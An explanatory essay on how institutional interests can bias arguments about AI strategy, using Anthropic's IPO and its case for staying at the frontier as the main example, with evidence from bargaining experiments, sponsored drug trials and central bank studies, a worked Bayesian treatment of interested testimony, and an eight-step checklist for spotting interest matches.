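# Motivated reasoning in AI strategy arguments that favor the arguer's own institution

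## What motivated reasoning is and which AI strategy arguments are at issue

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wish for a certain conclusion affects what evidence they look for, how they weigh it and when they stop looking, usually without their noticing. Psychologists developed the idea to explain individual judgment. It also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, because many of the people who argue most closely about it work for organizations that stand to gain or lose from the answer, such as laboratories that train AI models, companies that sell chips to those laboratories, and nonprofits that warn about AI. Their subject is macrostrategy, which is reasoning about which large courses of action (such as racing, pausing, cooperating or publishing) would make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

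### A company that warns, builds and sells shares

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of the offering at about $93.5 billion, of which some $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven firms, among them the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. (The $81.3 billion in some press reports leaves out shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy.)

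Before a company goes public in the United States, it must give investors a prospectus that lists the risks of its business. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the company also told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that those models' abilities may grow faster than its safety measures.

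Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained why the company builds AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also argued that a careful company lowers the risk from the whole industry, because rivals copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety.

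The people at Anthropic who argue that AI may be catastrophic, and that careful people, themselves included, should therefore build it, also own a good part of the company. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the 5,300 employees together own an estimated $232 billion in stock.

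An institutional interest is what an organization and its members stand to gain or lose from a conclusion, whether in money, jobs, influence or the sense of doing good. An interest match occurs when an argument recommends what the arguer's organization already does or would benefit from doing. Anthropic's case for building AI is an interest match, which is a reason to examine the argument more closely but does not show whether it is right.

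One reason for caution is that almost any statement by a company can match some interest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that warning of catastrophe gets Anthropic accused of hype, on the theory that a product dangerous enough to end the world must also be very powerful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the whole filing and made nearly the opposite complaint, that the company had downplayed the danger to sound like a normal business. The filing's warnings also have a more routine explanation, since every company that goes public has to list its risks. Even a call to slow down can look self-serving. When Amodei proposed one in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that his company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. Each of these readings supplies a motive, but they cannot all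 be the main explanation.

Belief and interest can also match without bias through a selection effect, in which people found or join organizations whose strategy they already believe in. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mostly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. These people believed in the strategy before they had significant shares. Selection explains well why the founders held the view in 2021, but it is a much poorer guide to whether they would drop it now, with $20 billion each at stake, if the evidence turned against it.

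### Kunda's account

The most influential account of how wishes affect judgment is Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which draws on the experimental literature. In this account, people may want an accurate answer, whatever it turns out to be, or they may want a particular answer. Both motives influence which strategies people use to recall, construct and evaluate beliefs. People who want accuracy rely on the strategies they consider most appropriate to the question, while people who want a particular answer rely on those they consider most likely to produce it.

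On this account, the wish affects belief indirectly, by changing how a person searches for evidence and weighs it. Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory wonders whether a six-month pause would make anyone safer. Past moratoriums that failed come to mind more readily than those that held. When predicting what would follow a pause, the engineer assumes that rivals would be much more cunning than regulators. The engineer reads a paper in favor of pausing closely for flaws but accepts a paper against it with little scrutiny. Each step looks like ordinary thinking, and the engineer may have spent a whole weekend working conscientiously on the question.

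Kunda also argued that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only as far as they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for them. They want a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they tend to abandon the conclusion if they can't make one.

This limit is very loose in AI strategy. Nobody has paused frontier AI development worldwide for a year and recorded what China did, or watched an AI system go from human-level ability to far beyond it. An intelligent person can give a respectable justification for several incompatible predictions about what would happen in such cases, so the facts do little to stop them from believing what they want. Ability and training may not help much either. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people's commitments affect their view of evidence, explained that goals can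 unconsciously steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found the effect in expert scientists. He added that this should humble us, unless we notice the bias only in people who disagree with us.

### Lying, honest error and lobbying

A motivated reasoner believes the claim being made, whereas a liar knows it is false or does not care. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at Boston University, argued that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei are not necessarily lying when they make grand predictions and have more likely come to believe their own promotion. Evidence of sincerity counts against a charge of lying, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning. Karpf could grant that Amodei's concern was genuine and still object to giving him the job of setting the industry's pace.

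Honest error, unlike motivated reasoning, does not come from wanting a particular conclusion. A forecaster who misreads a chart is as likely to err in one direction as the other, and will usually correct the mistake when someone points it out. A single wrong claim is therefore little evidence of its cause. A long run of errors that all favor the same employer is better evidence of motivated reasoning, as is a habit of finding a new justification each time an old one fails.

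Organizations pay lobbyists to advance their position with lawmakers or the public, and lobbyists can do this well whether or not they believe the position. Lobbying can overlap with motivated reasoning, since a policy employee may sincerely believe the company's position after absorbing it from colleagues. A company can also make its published work favor one side without changing anyone's beliefs, by promoting staff whose conclusions it likes, even if nobody there reasons badly.

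Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, because the wording is the same in each. "A pause would hand the lead to China" might be a lie, a slip, a lobbyist's brief, a motivated belief or a sound judgment. Kumar and colleagues warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. They accused many critics of AI of motivated reasoning and then examined the critics' arguments one by one, which is the right order.

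### The arguments in dispute

Four arguments come up often in macrostrategy, and each can support what some organization already does. Here, "frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time, and "capability" means what a model can do.

**The overhang argument** against pausing AI development is that steady progress is safer than a pause followed by a sudden jump in capability. While laboratories held back, chips would keep improving and researchers would keep finding better methods. This unused potential, called an overhang, could produce such a jump once someone put it to use.

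**The race argument** is the claim that an actor should build advanced AI quickly because a worse actor, such as a foreign government or a less careful company, will otherwise build it first. Amodei uses a version of this premise in his September 2026 essay when he writes that not building the technology may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also calls building it too fast reckless.

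**The frontier argument** is that an organization must have some of the most capable models to do useful safety work or influence others. In Amodei's version, a leading company can do more than a trailing one to move the rest of the industry toward better practices. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

**Arguments about takeoff speed** concern how quickly AI will go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. That depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Amodei wrote in September that this had begun across the industry and was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A slow takeoff would favor releasing models step by step and learning from each, while a fast one would favor urgency, which some people take as a reason to race and others as a reason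 to stop.

Pacing is a recent addition to the list. It means limiting how fast the most capable models advance, by agreement or by law. Unlike a pause, it allows progress to continue.

In each of these disputes, it helps to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the dispute. For the overhang argument, one crux is whether chip production and research would continue at full speed during a pause. For the race argument, it might be whether the rival would slow down if the leader did. Someone who cannot name any answer that would change their mind has probably stopped investigating, whatever their original motive.

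### Who has which interest

Share ownership is the easiest interest to measure. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, the stock price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Chip makers profit when laboratories buy computing power, and Mills put Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Since November, several chip makers, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and an arm of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, have also owned part of Anthropic.

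Salaries and grants give many more people a stake than equity does. A nonprofit that warns about AI needs donors who find the warning credible, and its staff would have to look for other work if the danger turned out to be small. Access is a subtler benefit. The first step of Amodei's pacing plan gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to a company, and he named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a candidate. An evaluator with that access can see things that nobody outside can, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

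Reputation matters most to people who have said something memorable in public. A forecaster known for predicting advanced AI by a certain year has an interest in reading the news as confirmation. Making preregistered forecasts changes that interest, because the forecaster's reputation then depends more on being right. A preregistered forecast is a dated prediction, published before the outcome is known, that includes a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

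Kumar and colleagues, academics themselves, dispute that academics are the neutral party they often appear to be in these debates. AI threatens the income and status of people who make a living from writing and expertise, which gives them a motive to accept weak arguments against it. The essay borrows the psychologist Paul Bloom's comparison of asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration. Strictly, that term means a project in which people who disagree decide in advance what evidence would shift each person's view, then gather it together.

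| Group | Main interests | A conclusion that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Equity, salary, reputation, moral identity | Careful builders should stay at the frontier |
| Chip makers | Sales, equity in laboratories | Demand for computing should keep growing |
| Safety nonprofits and evaluators | Grants, salary, access, moral identity | The danger is large and outside work can reduce it |
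| Forecasters | Reputation, audience, grants | Events are bearing out the earlier forecast |
| Academics | Salary, grants, reputation, professional status | AI cannot replace trained judgment |

Moral identity, the sense of being a person who does good, is the hardest of these interests to see and may be the hardest to give up. An employee who joined a laboratory to make AI safe would lose more than money by concluding that the laboratory makes things worse. So would someone who resigned in protest and built a public life on that decision, if they concluded that resigning was a mistake. The motive is not always discreditable. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer. These experiences give him a good reason to want faster medical progress.

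Anthropic's governance addresses some of these interests but not others. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board. This arrangement guards against bias from equity, although the seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust, according to NPR. Trustees without shares can still have reputations tied to the company, and they may believe in its mission as firmly as any employee.

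## How much an arguer's interest should lower your confidence

Few people doubt that money and loyalty can sway judgment, but it is harder to say how much, and whether they sway people who sincerely want the right answer. The best evidence comes from outside AI. Researchers have run experiments that assigned people a side at random, and reviewers in medicine have compared studies funded by manufacturers with other studies.

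### One lawsuit, two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment, in which pairs of graduate students negotiated over a lawsuit drawn from an actual Texas case. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) lays out the design. Both members of a pair received the same 27 pages of testimony and knew it. A Texas judge had also read the material and decided on an award, which the students did not know. Before negotiating, each student guessed the award and wrote down what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A student whose guess was within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a dollar.

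The pair then had half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of real money, and each side paid $5,000 in pretend legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the driver paid the judge's award of $30,560.

The researchers told some students which side they were on before they read the testimony, and told others only after they had read it and made their two estimates. McAdams (1998) reports that 72% of pairs settled in the first group and 94% in the second. The two sides' predictions and their ideas of a fair settlement differed only in the first group.

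People who have no side yet cannot favor it, so the lack of a difference in the second group is less informative than the settlement rate. Students who had formed a view while neutral mostly kept to it, or stayed close enough to it to settle, after they acquired a stake. By analogy, it matters whether someone at an AI laboratory worked through the case for and against a pause before applying for the job or first met it in a company briefing.

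In an earlier experiment with the same lawsuit, according to McAdams, the plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', a gap almost half the size of the judge's award. The students knew the other side would not see these guesses, so they had no reason to bluff. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the case again with business students and found a gap of $21,783 among the 26 pairs who got no help correcting for it.

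These samples were small. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019), the one direct replication, reran the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side first again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis shifted most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, and they traced the drop in settlements entirely to participants weighing the legal arguments in their own favor. The direction of the 1995 result is probably right, but the drop from 94% to 72% should not be taken as typical.

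A larger experiment makes the direction much harder to doubt. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, collected predictions from 391 law students over six semesters. The students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or serve as justices in a mock Supreme Court insider-trading case. Afterward they predicted anonymously who would win. Half of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with 40% of the mock justices and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. In five of the six semesters, students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less. The gap was about the same among students who had known their roles for five days. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

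Forty minutes in a classroom gives students a much weaker interest than a career would. But Spamann points out that a 30-point gap between the groups is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias at all.

Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for this effect because the bias outlasts the role and hence any motive to favor a side. A rival explanation is that people who have spent time building one side's case come to find it more coherent. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an unpublished experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read that fits either explanation. Participants investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned toward whichever party they worked for. If the rival explanation is right, an employee who drafts a laboratory's policy briefs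 could end up with slanted views even without wanting to favor the laboratory. Which explanation is right matters for curing the bias but makes little difference to how far a reader should trust the brief.

Experience does not seem to be a reliable protection either. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of professional negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The study asked each side which other school districts made a fair comparison for setting pay. Autor notes that this was not an experiment and that negotiators may give strategic answers. But much of the argument in AI strategy is also about which comparison to use, for example whether a pause would resemble the treaties that held or the ones that collapsed.

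### Studies that the manufacturer paid for

Medical research offers a test of how financial interest affects findings. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that rate, if 50 of every 100 other studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies also reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

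The reviewers also looked for the cause in three things medical researchers normally check: how studies assigned patients to treatments, how many patients dropped out and whether the write-up left out planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did no worse on any of these, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often than independent studies' conclusions did.

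A careful reader with a standard checklist would have found little wrong with most of the sponsored studies, but as a group they favored their sponsors. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) repeats the reviewers' list of ways bias can enter, from how researchers frame the question to the "spin" in their conclusions. A company can, for instance, introduce bias before the checklist applies by choosing a weak rival drug for comparison, and then run an impeccable trial. Some of the difference may not reflect bias, if manufacturers mostly pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

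An AI laboratory's interests can influence which questions it studies. It might publish a rigorous, accurate paper on what would go wrong during a pause in AI development but never commission one on what would go wrong without a pause.

### Suspicious convergence

AI labs often claim that a strategy that is good for them is also the best thing they could do for the world. Effective altruists call this kind of coincidence "suspicious convergence", because the best option for one goal is rarely the best for another, even when the goals are related.

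Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible strategies, and someone scores each for profit and for safety. If the scores are unrelated, the most profitable strategy has a 1 in 100 chance of also being the safest. If the scores are fairly closely related, with bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises only to about 1 in 10. The most profitable strategy would typically rank around eleventh for safety.

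The most profitable strategy is probably not the safest, even if many of the same things help both profit and safety. This is partly due to chance. Safety also depends on factors that don't affect profit, and among the many strategies that are nearly as profitable, one will probably do better on those factors. The two goals also conflict at the extremes. Hiring good engineers helps with both, but a company that wants the last few percent of profit eventually has to cut into safety work, such as the weeks it spends testing a model before release.

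It is much less surprising that the same option is best for both an institution and the public when there are few options, when the two goals nearly coincide, or when one option is far better than the rest. Protecting a model from theft preserves the company's revenue and also keeps the model away from criminals, so there is no need to look for a hidden motive when a laboratory recommends it. Modest claims are also much easier to believe. "Our safety team does some good" can be true of almost any laboratory, but "nothing else we could do with this money would do more good" is true only if the team does at least as much good as every option on a long list of alternatives.

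It is a worse sign when a recommendation stays the same even though a new consideration should have changed the ranking. A laboratory might have said in 2021 that it had to build large models because nobody could study safety without them. If outsiders later got access to such models, one would expect the laboratory to change its plan at least somewhat. If it keeps the same plan and gives new reasons, it may have chosen the plan before it had reasons for it.

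### The calculation

Convergence affects how likely a claim is before anyone argues for it, while the arguer's interest affects how much weight their assertion deserves as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, that weight depends on how likely the arguer would be to assert the claim if it were true, compared with if it were false.

If 100 of 200 claims are true, a reader starts with 50% confidence in each. If a disinterested arguer asserts 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, that makes 80 true assertions and 20 false ones, so a reader who hears one should be 80% confident in it.

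If an interested arguer asserts a claim with probability 0.95 when it is true and 0.7 when it is false, then out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the arguer will assert about 95 of the true claims and 70 of the false ones. About 58% of the asserted claims (95 out of 165) are true, so the assertion should raise a reader's confidence only slightly, from 50% to about 58%.

People stand to lose by speaking against their own interest, so they do it less often. Suppose they would assert such a claim with probability 0.3 if it is true and 0.03 if it is false. Given 100 true claims and 100 false ones, they would make 33 assertions, of which 30, or about 91%, would be true.

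The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (probability of asserting it if true ÷ probability of asserting it if false)

The ratio on the right is 4 for the disinterested arguer, about 1.36 for the interested one and 10 for the one speaking against interest. The same ratios apply to any starting confidence, such as the 10% a reader might give a claim that one strategy out of a hundred is best for both profit and safety.

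| Confidence before | After a disinterested arguer | After an interested arguer | After someone speaking against interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 13% | 53% |
| 50% | 80% | 58% | 91% |
| 80% | 94% | 84% | 98% |

In every row of the table, hearing the claim from an interested arguer leaves the reader slightly more confident in it. An arguer's interest makes their testimony less informative, and in the extreme worthless, but it does not make the claim false. The assertion would count as evidence against the claim only if the arguer were more likely to make it when the claim is false, and that is a much stranger accusation than bias.

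An interested arguer's silence can be stronger evidence than their assertions. The arguer in the example fails to assert only 5 of the 100 true claims but 30 of the 100 false ones. At those rates, if a chip maker's economists decline to say that demand for computing will keep growing, a reader who started at 50% confidence should drop to about 14%.

The probabilities in the example are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the interested arguer would make the claim if it were false. The drug studies offer a rough comparison. The interested arguer in the example makes the claim 1.65 times as often as the disinterested one (165 times versus 100), while sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions only 1.34 times as often as independent ones. To match the drug studies, the interested arguer would have to assert 92 of the true claims and 42 of the false ones, which would put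 the reader's confidence at 69%. But predictions about what a rival government would do during a pause lack the protocols, control groups and regulators that constrain drug trials, so 58% seems the better guess for AI strategy, although nobody has measured it.

Readers also have to be sure that a statement really goes against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted the prospectus to warn investors about catastrophic risk even if they thought the danger remote, so the warning may not be the damaging admission it looks like. If the warning was very likely whether the danger was serious or remote, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the warning is weak evidence of the danger.

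### Why colleagues are not independent witnesses

If many Anthropic employees signed a letter saying that careful companies should stay at the frontier, their agreement would be stronger evidence than the chief executive's word alone, but only if they had reached their views separately.

Five interested arguers who have never met and who got their information from different places can raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 82%, if each one's support multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.36 and all five together multiply them by about 4.6. They would provide less evidence if they all worked at the same company, read the same internal memos and owned the same shares. The company would have hired them partly because they agreed with its mission, and some of the people who stopped agreeing would have left. After the first arguer's support raised the reader's confidence to 58%,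 the other four would be likely to support the claim whether or not it was true. If each of them would do so with probability 0.97 when the claim is true and 0.95 when it is false, all four together would raise the reader's confidence to only about 60%.

Agreement between companies can be nearly as weak when they share interests. The chip makers that own part of Anthropic, for instance, are not outsiders when they support its strategy. A colleague provides much stronger evidence by working out an answer before seeing anyone else's, or by disagreeing in public. Insiders usually have something to lose by dissenting. Their dissent also shows that the organization's members do not all automatically say the same thing, which makes their agreement on other questions slightly stronger evidence.

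### Objections

Any rule for discounting people's arguments can become an excuse for the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis mocked a version of this mistake, which he called "Bulverism". In his story, five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother tells his father that he only says so because he is a man, and Ezekiel concludes that there is no need to refute an argument. Lewis held that one must show that a person is wrong before explaining how they came to be wrong.

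Lewis also gave a good example of the right approach. A man does his accounts and says he has a large balance at the bank, but a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can't learn anything about the balance by studying the man's psychology, so he has to check the sums. The wish matters only if the sums are wrong, in which case it may help explain the mistake.

This is right about arguments that a reader can check. Once the friend has gone through the accounts, the man's word adds nothing, so there is nothing left to discount. But much of the argument about AI strategy rests on evidence the public can't see. When a laboratory's staff say that their unreleased models make a pause more dangerous, or that they know from private conversations that a rival will not stop, they are asking outsiders to trust them. Sponsored drug studies also passed the usual checks and still leaned one way,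 so checking an argument has to include looking for what the arguer left out. The arguer's interest is a useful guide to where to look.

Another defense is the selection effect, since someone who was convinced of a strategy before joining the company did not get the belief from the salary. Evidence from working professionals can't easily rule this out. Spamann mentions a study in which practicing lawyers' predictions leaned toward their own clients, but notes that the lawyers had chosen which side to work for. Only random assignment can separate selection from motivated reasoning, and people are not randomly assigned to AI laboratories.

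The defense is a good reply to an accusation of bad faith, but it does little to make the testimony better evidence. If a laboratory hires only people who already accept the frontier argument, its staff will assert that argument whether it is true or false, even if every one of them reasoned impeccably before applying, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. To learn anything from their belief, one would need to know how many equally capable people considered the argument and turned the job down.

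Selection can also make laboratory insiders more reliable, because the people who understand a technology best may go to work where it is being built. Some of what looks like bias may then be inside knowledge. If so, insiders should also do better than outsiders on related questions that have since been settled, such as when models would reach a particular benchmark score. A good record on those questions is a reason to discount insiders' similar claims less, but it is weaker evidence that they are right about foreign governments.

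Anyone can make the charge against anyone, since nonprofits, academics and critics have interests too. If two arguers with equal but opposing interests contradict each other, their ratios cancel and the reader is back at 50%, with only the arguments to go on. Interests are seldom exactly equal. A $20 billion shareholding is a larger stake than a nonprofit salary, though the person on the salary may care more about having been right.

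In practice, people may discount only their opponents. In earlier research by Babcock and colleagues, participants who were told about the bias expected the other side to show it but seemed to think they were immune. A reader who already favors a pause will find it easy to apply 0.95 and 0.7 to an Nvidia executive while treating a campaigner as disinterested. Someone who works for a laboratory will tend to do the reverse.

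These objections limit the discount to what a reader takes on trust, which is often less than it first appears. Whether chip factories would keep running during a pause depends partly on order books and construction times, which analysts can look up. How a rival government would respond is much harder to check, so the speaker's interest should count for more there. A single argument often contains both kinds of premise, and a reader who discounts all of it because of who made it also discounts premises they could have checked.

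## Steps for checking whether an argument serves the arguer's institution

Before discounting an argument because of its author's interest, a reader has to establish that the argument's conclusion matches that interest and, if possible, how the match arose. The table lists eight steps for doing this, in order. Some can establish only the match, while others help distinguish motivated reasoning from a selection effect.

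| Step | What to do | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the claim and the action it recommends | With step 2, an interest match |
| 2 | Record what the organization was doing or had committed to on that date | With step 1, an interest match |
| 3 | Find out which came first, the belief or the interest | Motivated reasoning or selection |
| 4 | See what informed people with no stake, or the opposite stake, conclude | Whether the organization's view leans |
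| 5 | Find a moment when the interest changed and see whether the argument changed with it | Motivated reasoning or selection |
| 6 | Ask whether the opposite premise would have led to the same recommendation | Motivated reasoning or selection |
| 7 | Look for costly acts that the argument required and the organization performed | Whether the organization acts as if it believes the argument |
| 8 | Assess the argument itself | Whether the claim is true |

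Staff at a hypothetical laboratory argue that AI is safer when companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers.

### Steps 1 and 2: the claim and the interest

The claim being checked should recommend a specific action, such as "We should publish the weights of our next model, because outsiders will find flaws we missed." A claim like "Openness is good for safety" is too general to compare with an interest. The checker should copy the claim in the organization's own words, with its date, because the checker can easily shift its meaning toward what they already suspect when paraphrasing.

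The record of interests should cover products, contracts, hiring and announced plans as they stood on that date. Commitments matter because a company that has signed for five years of computing power has a reason to prefer conclusions that would let it use that power. The record should also include interests that point the other way. Publishing weights lets competitors copy the invented laboratory's work, but suppose the laboratory also rents out computers and free models bring in customers. Its argument for publishing is then, on balance, an interest match. The same argument would go against the interest of a company that makes its money by charging for access to its models.

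### Step 3: which came first

The checker looks for the earliest dated statement of the belief by the people who now argue for it, for example in a thesis, an old blog post or an email released in a lawsuit. If the laboratory's chief scientist argued for publishing weights as a graduate student, the salary did not produce the belief, and selection is the better explanation. Selection is much less plausible if nobody there expressed the belief until three months after the sales team decided to give models away.

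Dates can mislead in both directions. People often hold a view for years before they write it down, and a student who hopes to work at a laboratory already has an interest in its strategy. An early date is also weak evidence of why someone still holds the belief.

### Step 4: what people with other stakes conclude

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for central banks. Since 2008, these banks have bought huge amounts of bonds and other assets to support the economy, a policy called quantitative easing. When their own researchers study whether it worked, they are judging their employer's policy. The paper compares 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area. All the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. Central bankers were still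 more optimistic when the comparison covered only published papers, and when it allowed for the kind of economic model used.

Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank had the opposite stake, since the bank's leaders had publicly criticized the policy. Studies with Bundesbank co-authors found the policy less effective at raising output than academic studies did, although the statistical evidence for this difference is weak.

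This comparison is about as good as such comparisons get, but it can't separate motivated reasoning from selection. Fabo and colleagues point out that economists who believe in intervention may go to work for central banks while skeptics end up in universities. Management may also influence the findings. An estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with a career gain of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. Of the 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said that management always reviews papers before release.

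People with no stake are hard to find. Academics need to publish, and journals prefer papers that find an effect, so academic studies may be biased in the same direction as the central banks' studies, making the banks' bias look smaller than it is. Scholars outside AI companies can have a stake in their own earlier work. For example, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter essay that disputes the company's view of the race with China, relies partly on its author's own book, which found long timelines for more than ten earlier technologies.

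### Step 5: when the interest changes

People who joined an organization because they believed in its strategy should keep believing in it when it is no longer profitable, unless they learn something new. Suppose a laboratory that publishes its model weights comes to have the best models in the world and could earn far more by charging for access. If its staff then start writing that publishing weights is reckless, and cite nothing they didn't already know, the money is a more likely explanation than the evidence. If they keep publishing the weights, that counts strongly in their favor.

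In *Institutional Flip-Flops*, Posner and Sunstein discuss people in American politics who passionately defend a position on the filibuster or the president's powers, then switch when it no longer helps their side. They attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which short-term political commitments make a difficult institutional question look easy, and they offer survey evidence that it plays a significant role. But they also allow that people can change position because they have learned something, since someone who has lived under a powerful president may reasonably come to want more limits on the office.

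In a reply, Tushnet (2016) objected that a party is a "they" and not an "it", so an apparent reversal may come from different people. *Why liberals and conservatives flipped* (2019) describes this happening in American views of judicial review, the courts' power to strike down laws. As the parties gradually switch positions, older legal thinkers may keep their beliefs while younger ones adopt the new view. A laboratory that grows from dozens of employees to thousands can reverse itself the same way, without anyone changing their mind. The checker should therefore follow named individuals as well as the organization. If the old staff keep their views and new hires supply the new argument, perhaps nobody reasoned badly, even though the organization now makes an argument that favors it.

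The best test is whether the argument changes when an event the arguer did not choose, such as a new law or a rival's surprise release, changes the arguer's interests. Resigning from a laboratory also changes a person's interests, but someone who resigns and then criticizes the laboratory may well have changed their mind first and resigned for that reason.

### Step 6: the opposite premise

Suppose the laboratory's staff wrote that it was safe to publish their models' weights because the models were too weak to do harm. Two years later, they write that it is important to publish the weights because the models are now so powerful that no company should keep them to itself. The recommendation stayed the same even though the premise reversed, so the staff may have chosen the recommendation before they had reasons for it. Selection explains this less well, because people who joined because of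 the first premise should have had second thoughts when it failed.

Finding two real documents is better than imagining what the organization would have said, since a hostile checker can imagine almost anything. Some recommendations also survive a change of premise for good reasons, just as a driver should wear a seat belt on both dry and icy roads. If publishing weights is like that, the staff should be able to give a reason that holds under both premises, such as that outsiders find flaws in weak and strong models alike. Their case is stronger if they gave that reason before the premise changed.

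### Step 7: costly acts

Anyone can say that they are worried about safety. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on how states convince each other that they are serious, explains why an expensive act can be more persuasive: a person who means it may pay a price that a person who doesn't is unlikely to pay. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and distinguishes four kinds of cost:

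- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be costly to break, such as a promise to test models. It is good evidence only if someone would notice a breach and make the organization pay for it.
- **Sunk costs** are part of the price from the start, such as the cost of building test facilities.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, such as the cost of accounting for how a data center uses its chips year after year.
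- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the organization may recover them. Research into making models easier to understand is an example, and it is weaker evidence because customers may pay more for such models.

The checker should list the acts that the argument requires before looking at what the organization did. If the invented laboratory wants outsiders to find flaws, it should publish the safety tests its models failed and give outsiders time to report problems before it builds the next model. If it publishes the weights, which brings in customers, but hides the failed tests, its staff are applying their argument only where doing so earns the laboratory money.

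According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare. Withholding the model meant giving up sales, and a company that didn't care about the danger would have been less likely to do that, though it might still have done so to avoid blame for attacks or because a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. The decision is decent evidence that Anthropic took the hacking risk seriously, but little evidence for the frontier argument, which did not require withholding the model.

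An institution's failure to act on its own warnings is harder to interpret than action would be. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing laboratories, each with private evidence of danger. Each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. In the model, fear of falling behind can lead them to require too much evidence before acting. A laboratory's leaders may therefore believe their own warnings and still do nothing.

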